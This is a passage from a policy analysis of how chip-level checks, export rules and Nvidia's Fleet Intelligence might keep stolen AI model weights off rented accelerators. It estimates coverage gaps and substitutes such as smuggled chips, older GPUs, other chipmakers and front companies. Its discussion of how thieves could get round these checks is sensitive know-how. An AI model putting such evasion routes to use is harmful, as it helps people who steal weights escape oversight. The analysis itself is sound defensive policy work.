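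Some other clauses would help a weight check indirectly. Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user, which is much of the information needed for the register of serial numbers. The record's usefulness against Harbour would depend on whether "end-user" meant the host or its customers. Commerce could also vary its requirements by region and company, and so demand more from an unknown host than from a large cloud company.

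The exclusions are a bigger problem. The definition of a covered chip leaves out separate CPUs, but current attestation relies on the CPU as well as the GPU. The requirements also apply only to chips that cross a border or change hands abroad, so a host could keep the accelerators it already has without adding anything to them.

The Chip Security Act has met little opposition in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* (The Ripon Advance). In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), the chairman presented it as a way to keep chips from the Chinese military. By July, unnamed sources expected the Senate's defence bill to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

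On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the final defence package, according to a Bloomberg report by Eastland. Her sources described only minimal changes to the bill. Negotiators had not released the final text when the report appeared, and both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century. Eastland describes the mechanism as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so I see no indication in her report that workload verification is back in the bill.

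### The November 2026 rule on remote access

American export controls traditionally apply when a chip is shipped, so a Chinese company could rent accelerators abroad that it could not buy. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to restrict this. An interim final rule can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. Under the rule, a data center needs a licence to give companies headquartered in China or other listed countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

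That unit combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. To calculate it, engineers multiply the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

Eastland calls the rule a first step toward blocking Chinese firms from clusters that could train advanced models. A threshold of 750 H100s makes sense for that purpose, although Harbour's 16 is only about 2% of that. The AI Overwatch Act, which lawmakers have cleared for the same defence package, also has provisions against remote access by Chinese AI firms.

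The rule also requires hosts to check their customers, and it requires licences for chips going to five countries where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion. Both requirements could support a weight check, although neither concerns the model a customer runs. A host that has to investigate Harbour's ownership might discover who controls it. BIS could attach a condition on weights to those licences, and it could offer faster licences to hosts that agree to workload attestation.

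Customer checks and weight checks would fail in different situations. Customer checks depend on finding out who Harbour really is, so a convincing front company can defeat them. A weight check would catch an exact copy no matter who rented the machine, but a disguised file might escape a blocklist. A host that used both checks would force the thief to hide both its identity and its model.

### What "licensed" would mean in US law

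The November rule also removed the American export control on model weights, numbered 4E091, which Commerce had created in January 2025. The control covered unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers would have needed a licence for many transfers abroad. Commerce had announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the larger rule that contained the control.

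If Commerce had kept and enforced the control, it might have helped against Harbour. American export rules forbid people from knowingly storing or using an item that someone has exported illegally. If the theft counted as an illegal export, a host that learned of it from an attestation report could have broken US law by leaving the weights on its servers. Without the control, the argument that the host broke the law is much weaker.

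A weight licence has no obvious counterpart in US export law. In the simplest sense, it would mean permission from the model's owner. A closed model's weights are probably a trade secret, and US law makes it a crime to steal a trade secret or knowingly receive a stolen one. Prosecutors can pursue conduct abroad if part of the crime took place in the United States, for example if an intruder copied the weights from American servers.

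Ownership would be enough for a blocklist, because a host would need a developer's signed permission only for closed models the developer had registered. Commerce could require hosts to respect these permissions as a condition of buying chips, even though it no longer controls the weights.

An allowlist needs a public authority to approve models that have no American owner or that their owner has released to the public. Commerce could try to write the list into chip export licences, since its power over chips does not depend on having an export control on weights. But these licences normally name a customer and a use, and adding a list of permitted models would be much more intrusive. It would be safer for Congress to create the model licence by law, name the issuer and give companies a right of appeal.

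Ending the export control on model weights also makes the Chip Security Act harder to use for this purpose. One reason the Act permits for adding a new mechanism is to improve compliance with the Export Control Reform Act. A check for stolen weights would easily have qualified while the control was in force. Commerce would now have to justify the check by another aim, such as finding Chinese companies that rent accelerators under false names.

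### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can see

Nvidia requires neoclouds outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, which is the closest existing example of imposing such a requirement by contract. Huang told senators that the company had deployed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", as quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Eastland reports that the tool's location data can support US government audits.

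Patience writes that the tool tracks more than 100,000 GPUs. A single large cloud company may own more than 100,000. Patience also writes that the requirement applies to "certain" foreign cloud providers, but Eastland describes it as applying to neoclouds outside the US generally, so it is unclear whether Harbour could find an exempt provider.

As far as Nvidia's public descriptions show, Fleet Intelligence does not read the model or the customer's data. Its activity readings might reveal undisguised training, as similar readings did in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, but they could not identify a particular set of weights.

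When Nvidia announced the tool, it described the program that hosts install as read-only, meaning it cannot change a GPU's settings, and planned to publish the source code, which would let hosts confirm what the program collects. It is harder to judge how secure the tool is against a dishonest host. A GPU can sign a statement of its identity with a key that the host cannot reach, but the readings of its activity pass through a server that the host controls. Nvidia has not explained in detail how it would detect falsified readings.

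The tool could still become part of a weight-reporting scheme. Nvidia already has a way to collect regular reports from foreign hosts and a contract that obliges hosts to send them. It would need to add a trustworthy measurement of the weights, signed by the GPU. Hosts would probably object, and so might some supporters of location checks. The CAIS Action Fund defends network location checks partly by arguing that the software could not monitor workloads.

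### Foster's licence check at startup

The bill that Representative Foster plans for 2027 would go further than Fleet Intelligence by requiring chips to verify a licence before going online. Patience notes that Foster's party, the Democrats, will take control of Congress in January, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The firmware would probably check for a valid licence when the host switches on an accelerator, much as in offline licensing. Harbour's host would pass this check because its chips are legal.

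The licence check also happens at the wrong time to restrict weights. A check at nine in the morning cannot cover a file that Harbour loads at ten, so the firmware would have to check weights every time a program loaded them. According to published accounts of his plan, Foster has not proposed this.

His bill would still settle the hardest political question, which is whether legally sold chips may need a government's continuing permission to run. If Congress accepted that for export licences, a later law could require the firmware to check model weights too. Foreign buyers would have good reason to expect this, and some might switch to Chinese accelerators first.

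### New chips and old ones

The Chip Security Act's deadlines give an idea of how long the legal work could take. The dates below assume that the June 2026 text becomes law on December 31, 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirement | One year | End of 2027 |
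| First study of improvements | Two years | End of 2028 |
| Requirement for improvements, if Commerce wants one | Two years after the study | End of 2030 |

Rehman notes that these are upper limits, so Commerce could move faster, but a weight check introduced through the study of improvements might not become mandatory until the end of 2030.

Designing new hardware could take about as long. If work started in January 2027, the estimate that Ansari cites for on-chip metering (18 months to four years of development, plus four years of deployment) would give these dates:

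fastest: mid-2028 for the design, mid-2032 for wide deployment

slowest: early 2031 for the design, early 2035 for wide deployment

A weight check has to identify a model as well as count operations, so the later dates seem more realistic for a check built into the silicon. By then developers will have replaced today's models many times. A scheme that starts working in 2032 would protect the models in use at that point but do almost nothing about weights stolen in 2027.

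Firmware could make some of this possible sooner, as work on location checks suggests. Transformer describes a method in which a trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometers and the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A chip that passes this test with a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in mainland China.

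Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, which already contain the necessary key. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that rolling out the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and, at the most optimistic, take six months. The method would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. These sums are small for the chip industry.

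Today's attestation reports do not show where a server is, and a location check would add that information. The signed reply to the check could also include a hash of the loaded weights, if the GPU had a reliable way to compute it. Computing that hash reliably is much more work than answering a message, and nobody has published a working version.

| Function | Could hosts add it to Hopper or newer accelerators they already own? |
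|---|---|
| Proving the chip's identity | Already possible |
| Proving its approximate location | Yes, with a software or firmware update |
| Reporting a hash of the weights | Probably, if Nvidia wrote the firmware |
| Refusing unlicensed weights | Perhaps, but Nvidia would have to close the ordinary mode that avoids the check |
| Counting work or restarts with a counter no host can reset | Probably not without new circuits |
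| Erasing secrets when someone opens the case | No; it needs a new enclosure |

Older GPUs, which lack Nvidia's confidential mode, would mostly remain outside the scheme. Newer ones would be covered only if the host installed the new firmware. An honest host might delay an update that brings it no benefit, and a host that was helping Harbour would refuse. Downgrade protections don't solve this, because they stop a chip from returning to old firmware after an update but don't force the host to install the update.

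BIS could get around this by requiring a host to update all its existing accelerators before it gets a licence for new ones, and Nvidia could put the same condition in its supply contracts. Large hosts would probably comply because they buy new chips constantly. A small host content with its old H100s could ignore the condition, and might profit from customers who prefer accelerators without the check.

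## Estimating how much of the rental route would close

One small host with unchecked H100s would be enough for Harbour, because a single copy of a frontier model needs so few chips. Leading developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so a large open model has to stand in for the stolen one. Mistral (2026) gives the size of its open model Mistral Large 4 as 1.05 trillion parameters. The model uses only 52 billion of them, about 5%, for any one token. But different tokens need different parts of the model, so the accelerators have to keep all of it in memory. At one byte per parameter:

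1.05 trillion × 1 byte = 1,050 GB

1,050 GB ÷ 80 GB per H100 = 13.1, so at least 14 H100s

Hosts usually rent out H100s in servers of eight, so Harbour would need two servers, leaving 230 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At half a byte per parameter, the model shrinks to 525 gigabytes and fits on one server. Newer chips have more memory. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a post by Umans, a company that hosts open models, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes and runs on two servers with eight B200s each, or on one server with eight B300s.

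By the standards of export control this is a tiny rental, about 2% of the threshold in the November rule on remote access. The rent is also modest. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, from a chip research firm, lists a retail price of $2.05 an hour for an H200, which has more memory than an H100. For 16 of them over 30 days:

16 × 24 × 30 × $2.05 ≈ $23,600

### From one copy to 100,000 agents

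The model's memory requirements set the minimum number of chips needed to run it. Beyond that, the number depends on how many people or programs use the model at once.

For ordinary chat, SemiAnalysis measured Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, on H200s. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. When every user received 30 tokens a second, each GPU processed 974 tokens a second, of which about a ninth were output:

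974 ÷ 9 = 108 output tokens a second

108 ÷ 30 = 3.6 users per GPU, or about 29 per server

SemiAnalysis itself lists about 30 simultaneous users, which therefore appears to be the figure for an eight-GPU server.

Agents put a heavier load on the chips because they call the model repeatedly as they work through a task, and each call includes a long history. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the answers become too slow. The sessions run for up to 200 turns, and the average request has about 27,000 tokens of input. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a somewhat larger model than Mistral's, Nvidia reports 1.4 agents per H200 at the slowest speed in the test, and 57.5 per GB300, a newer GPU that comes in racks of 72.

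The table applies these results to 1,000 and 100,000 simultaneous users. The rents are based on $2.05 an hour for an H200 and $3.00 for a GB300. The GB300 figure is the retail price that SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* lists for the closely related B300.

| Use | Users per GPU | GPUs for 1,000 | GPUs for 100,000 | Monthly rent for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat on H200s | 3.75 | 267 | 26,700 | $39 million |
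| Coding agents on H200s | 1.4 | 715 | 71,400 | $105 million |
| Coding agents on GB300s | 57.5 | 18 | 1,740 | $3.8 million |

The 41-fold gap probably overstates the difference between the two chips. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200s without Nvidia's help and warns that they may have more room to improve. In SemiAnalysis's chat tests with the older model DeepSeek R1, a B300 handled less than twice as many tokens a second as an H200. Nvidia and Artificial Analysis also describe the slowest speed differently, as 30 and 20 tokens a second respectively.

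Even so, the newest racks change what a small rental can do. Three GB300 racks stay just under the November threshold, according to lawyers writing in the National Law Review, and at Nvidia's rate they would run:

3 × 72 × 57.5 = 12,420 agents

A thief could therefore run thousands of agents without renting enough computing power to cross the line that the Commerce Department has drawn.

### What 99% coverage leaves out

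Coverage is the share of rentable accelerators that the scheme reaches. A figure of 99% sounds almost complete, but the thief cares about how many chips remain. Suppose renters can choose among accelerators equivalent to ten million H100s, and the scheme covers 99% of them:

10,000,000 × 1% = 100,000 uncovered

100,000 ÷ 16 = 6,250 copies of Harbour's model

The same calculation gives very different results for thieves who want to work on a larger scale. An H200 counts as one H100 here because the two chips have the same peak speed.

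| Coverage | Uncovered chips | Single copies on 16 GPUs | Groups of 1,000 agents on H200s | Services with 100,000 agents on H200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000,000 | 62,500 | About 1,400 | 14 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 6,250 | About 140 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 625 | About 14 | None |

At 99% coverage, only one thief could run a service for 100,000 agents, and that thief would have to rent most of the world's uncovered chips. The scheme would have to cover more than 99.9998% of chips to prevent even one copy of the model from running on 16 GPUs.

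Ten million is illustrative, but close to one published estimate. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, then the capacity that leading American developers use, which left about 9 million for rent.

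A few large companies own most of the world's accelerators, so the first part of coverage should be easy. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all five ran the check, other owners would still hold 29% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, or 5.8 million. Many of those are in China or not for rent, but Harbour needs only 16.

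How much of the rental route would close also depends on where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves roughly 18% in the rest of the world, where the rental route operates. A requirement on overseas hosts would not stop a front company from renting in the United States, although American police could seize the servers there.

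Uncovered chips may also already be rented. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that GPU-hour prices rose by about 30% this year as OpenAI and Anthropic rented more capacity. A shortage would hinder a thief looking for 70,000 chips much more than one looking for 16, who could offer a small host twice the market rate.

The thief also doesn't need all its chips in one place. In a training run, thousands of GPUs have to exchange results constantly, but each copy of a finished model works on its own. Harbour's owners could spread 50 copies over 50 hosts in a dozen countries. This wouldn't slow the model down, but it would make discovery more likely, because each extra host is another company that might ask questions.

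### Old chips shrink as a share and stay in use

New accelerators could arrive with the check built in, so coverage would rise as hosts bought them. How quickly it rose would depend on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled in 2025, and that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, of which 12 to 16 million were running.

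These numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that an H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which is only an approximate guide to how well it runs a model. For most of the estimates for particular chips, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in new capacity at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose the whole stock grows at that rate from 20 million, every accelerator sold from January 2028 has the check, and nobody adds it to older ones:

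| End of year | All chips sold (H100-equivalents) | Chips without the check | Share without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 125 million | 125 million | 100% |
| 2028 | 313 million | 125 million | 40% |
| 2029 | 781 million | 125 million | 16% |
| 2030 | 1,953 million | 125 million | 6.4% |

The share without the check falls quickly, but the number of unchecked chips doesn't fall until hosts start to scrap them. In 2030 the unchecked 6.4% would still be six times as much computing power as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. January 2028 is an optimistic start date for a weight check, given how long the rules and the engineering would take.

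Growth could easily be slower. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep rising. If the stock grew by only 50% a year after 2027, 30% of it would still lack the check at the end of 2030.

Scrapping old chips will help eventually. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because accelerators last for several years and recent sales make up most of the stock. Hosts that can't get more power from the grid have a reason to replace their chips sooner. By Nvidia's figures, a megawatt supports 61,400 agents on GB300s and 2,600 on H200s, so these hosts would earn far more with new chips. But they might sell the old ones rather than destroy them, and Harbour's owners would want to buy a second-hand server.

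A firmware update could cover the old chips that support confidential computing, namely Hopper and newer. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts about 461,000 Hopper GPUs in the clusters it tracks, compared with 41,000 of the earlier A100s. The update could therefore cover most old chips in large data centers, if their hosts agreed to install it.

Thieves would get less output from old chips, especially if someone was waiting for an answer. SemiAnalysis found that an H200 running DeepSeek R1 at 50 tokens a second per user processed 982 tokens a second in total. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, an H100 processed 74 at the same speed per user, and a million tokens cost $4.38 instead of $0.34. At full load, with no speed target, the H100 processed 1,376 tokens a second and the H200 processed 2,965.

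Good software narrows the gap further. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running a DeepSeek model on 96 H100s, with separate machines for reading prompts and writing answers. Each eight-GPU server produced 22,300 output tokens a second, or about 1.9 billion a day. The H100 dates from 2022, and chips of that age would serve an intelligence agency well for sorting through stolen emails overnight.

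### Substitutes for a checked rental

A thief who can't use a checked machine has several alternatives. The prices and quantities are for 2026 where published figures exist.

| Substitute | Who could use it | Available scale | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older rented chips without the check | Anyone with a convincing front company | Probably millions of H100-equivalents | Slow answers, or up to 13 times the price per token |
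| Chips from makers outside the scheme | Anyone, if the scheme covers only Nvidia | Thousands in one place | Between almost nothing and 2.6 times the price per token |
| Servers the thief buys and runs | A group with half a million dollars and some engineers | Tens of chips for a gang, thousands for a state | About $480,000 for 16 GPUs, plus power and staff |
| Smuggled chips | Mainly Chinese companies and agencies | Hundreds of thousands | A smuggler's markup and the risk of seizure |
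| Chips that China may import legally | Chinese companies | Up to a million H200s on paper | Approval from both governments |
| Chinese chips | The Chinese state and Chinese companies | Tens of thousands or more a year | Poor software and scarce memory |

A scheme that relies on Nvidia's firmware would not cover AMD, the most obvious alternative maker. SemiAnalysis estimates that serving a trillion-parameter model at 30 tokens a second per user costs $0.91 per million tokens on AMD's older MI300X and $0.35 on Nvidia's H200. AMD's newer chips are much closer to Nvidia's in cost. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* lists $0.15 for the MI355X and $0.14 for Nvidia's B200. Congress could impose the same duty on AMD because it is an American company, but a contract between Nvidia and its customers could not bind AMD.

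A thief who buys hardware doesn't need a host. At the $30,000 per GPU assumed earlier, 16 H200s cost about as much as renting them for 20 months. Buying is a poor deal for a thief who wants the model for a few weeks, but a reasonable one for an organisation that expects to steal the next model as well.

Smuggling already supplies far more chips than it takes to run a stolen model. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. In late 2024, researchers for CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers of single cards who stated their stock reported about 400 on average, although CNAS calls the data unreliable. Enforcement can reduce this supply. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and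 Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require export permits, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk.

The legal supply could be just as large. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a US rule from January would permit exports of up to a million chips to China. King writes that each customer may reportedly buy no more than 75,000 H200s. At Nvidia's rate of 1.4 agents per chip, that many would support 105,000 coding agents. So far the Chinese government has told companies to hold off on buying, and a Reuters report in The Standard describes Nvidia's revenue from sales to Chinese data centers as near zero.

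80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits this year. If each card had 32 gigabytes of memory, 17 of them could hold Harbour's model at half a byte per parameter. They would run it slowly, because gaming cards lack the fast links that connect server GPUs.

The Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei depends heavily on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented.

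These weaknesses matter a lot for China's attempt to match the American industry, but very little for running one stolen model. A service for 100,000 agents needs about 1,740 GB300s. If Huawei's chips needed ten times as much rated computing power to do the same work, the service would take between 11% and 28% of a year's output. A service for 1,000 agents would take less than 0.3%.

Chinese companies could also use chips they already rent from foreign clouds, which King's lower estimate puts at about 670,000 H100-equivalents. A company with a large, open and well-documented rental could run the stolen model on a few of the rented machines and would not need Harbour. The November rule should shrink this pool. A weight check would help with the rest, because the host would otherwise have no reason to suspect a customer it knew well.

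### Effects on three kinds of thief

The check can stop a thief, delay it, raise its costs or leave evidence, and which of these happens depends heavily on who the thief is. Ansari also separates commercial, non-state and state adversaries, and argues that governance hardware should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than to make it impossible. The judgments in this table assume that the check works as intended on most rentable chips but not all.

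| Effect | Criminal group | Company selling the model | State with its own data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops it | Only if it lacks the skill to find other chips | Often, at large scale | No |
| Delays it | Days to months | Months or longer | Hardly |
| Raises its cost | By thousands or hundreds of thousands of dollars | By enough to ruin the business | By the value of the chips it diverts |
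| Leaves evidence | If it tries a checked machine first | Very likely | Only if it rents abroad |

A criminal group probably wants a stolen model for fraud or hacking. Two H200 servers, each with a compressed copy, could serve about 60 sessions at 30 tokens a second:

60 × 30 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 156 million tokens a day

That would be plenty for a gang that writes tailored scam messages or searches stolen source code for flaws. If the check turned the gang away from a large cloud, it could try a smaller host, buy second-hand GPUs or hijack a company's account. The check would stop only gangs that gave up easily, but many may do so, because they can download a slightly weaker open model for free and use it legally on any chip. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed the best closed models in hacking skills by only six or seven months.

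That short lead also makes delay more valuable. If a check kept the gang from using a stolen model for six months, companies would have that time to fix their software. By the end of it, open models would have most of the stolen model's hacking ability, and the check would not prevent the harm they made possible.

The few chips left uncovered would not be enough for a company that wants to sell access to the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which it used for research and to serve around a billion users. A much smaller competitor would still need tens of thousands of chips continuously, and would struggle to find that many uncovered chips at 99% coverage. A business also has customers, bank accounts and managers that a court can reach, so a single report with a matching hash could lead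 to its closure.

The benefit depends on how many companies would steal weights. Companies that can use distillation have less need to steal. Distillation is also safer for them, and a weight check can't detect it. 80,000 Hours cites an IFP estimate that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, as much as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips.

A state with its own data centers doesn't need the rental route. King's comparison implies that China owned roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies about 2 million. Harbour's 16 chips would be less than 0.002% of either total. Even 71,400 H200s, enough for 100,000 agents, would be between 4% and 7%. The state would have to take those chips from companies that were using them, but that would be a small sacrifice if the model is useful for espionage or war. States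 with few accelerators of their own are closer to the criminal group's position, though they have bigger budgets and better-hidden front companies.

Supporters of partial coverage can reply that scale still matters. A state might want millions of agents working on weapons research or on its own AI development, and a thief with a few thousand uncovered chips could not run that many. This is a good argument for covering the large clouds first. It is strongest for uses where each extra agent adds something, such as running many experiments or monitoring an entire population's messages.

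It applies poorly to harm that requires only one success. An agent needs to find a flaw in a power company's software only once, and a person who wants instructions for a pathogen needs only one successful conversation. Sixteen chips could be enough for either, if the model is capable. The amount of work per chip is also rising. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as many agents. Much of the gain comes from newer chips with faster memory and links, so a thief with old hardware would benefit less.

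The check may be most useful for the evidence it produces. A developer that hasn't noticed a theft would learn of it from the first matching report, and could then look for the intruder and warn likely targets. But Harbour's owners would also hear about the check. A careful thief would alter the file or avoid checked hosts, so most matches would come from careless thieves. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users toward offshore hosts and local machines, where nobody can observe them, and the check could have the same effect. Investigators would then lose the contract and payment record that Harbour leaves with its host, since a thief with two second-hand servers in a basement creates no such records.

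### Comparison with other safeguards

Developers and governments could spend the same money on preventing theft in the first place. A simple formula shows how the two compare:

remaining risk = chance of theft × (1 − share of thieves who depend on rental × chance that the check stops them)

Nobody knows the real values, so these are invented. If a model has a 10% chance of being stolen, 40% of the likely thieves depend on rented chips and the check stops half of those:

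with the check alone: 10% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 8%

with better security that halves the chance of theft: 5%

with both: 5% × 0.8 = 4%

The check removes two percentage points of risk on its own, but only one after the developer has improved its security. To reduce risk as much as halving theft would, the check would have to stop every thief who depended on rental, and half of all thieves would have to depend on rental. Better security also protects against a state with its own data centers, the thief most able to steal the weights and least affected by the check.

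Security can't eliminate the risk, so the weight check looks more attractive to someone who expects a determined state to break in eventually. But such a state is also likely to have its own chips.

Encrypting weights in use helps prevent theft, though it can't help once a readable copy has leaked. It matters more as developers rent capacity from more companies, and it is useful even if many hosts don't adopt it. Encryption therefore seems the better first use of confidential computing.

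Identity checks compete with the weight check more directly, because both are meant to stop Harbour at the host. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the US government can't know how Chinese companies are using rented chips. Under the November rule, sellers must find out whether a data center has screened its customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule gives operators that already serve the restricted companies 90 days to get a licence, as The Vanguard USA reports, while a weight check would take years.

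Besides the risk of a convincing front company, Ansari notes that a customer whom one provider turns away can split its work among several others. Suppose identity checks miss 40% of front companies and a weight check misses half of the stolen models that reach a host. If the two failed independently, together they would miss:

40% × 50% = 20%

The true figure would be higher, because some failures tend to occur together. A host that was helping Harbour would accept its false papers and also let it use an unchecked machine. A well-run intelligence service would both prepare a good front company and alter the weights. The second check helps most against a thief who is good at one kind of deception but careless about the other, such as a gang with an excellent forger and an unaltered copy of the model.
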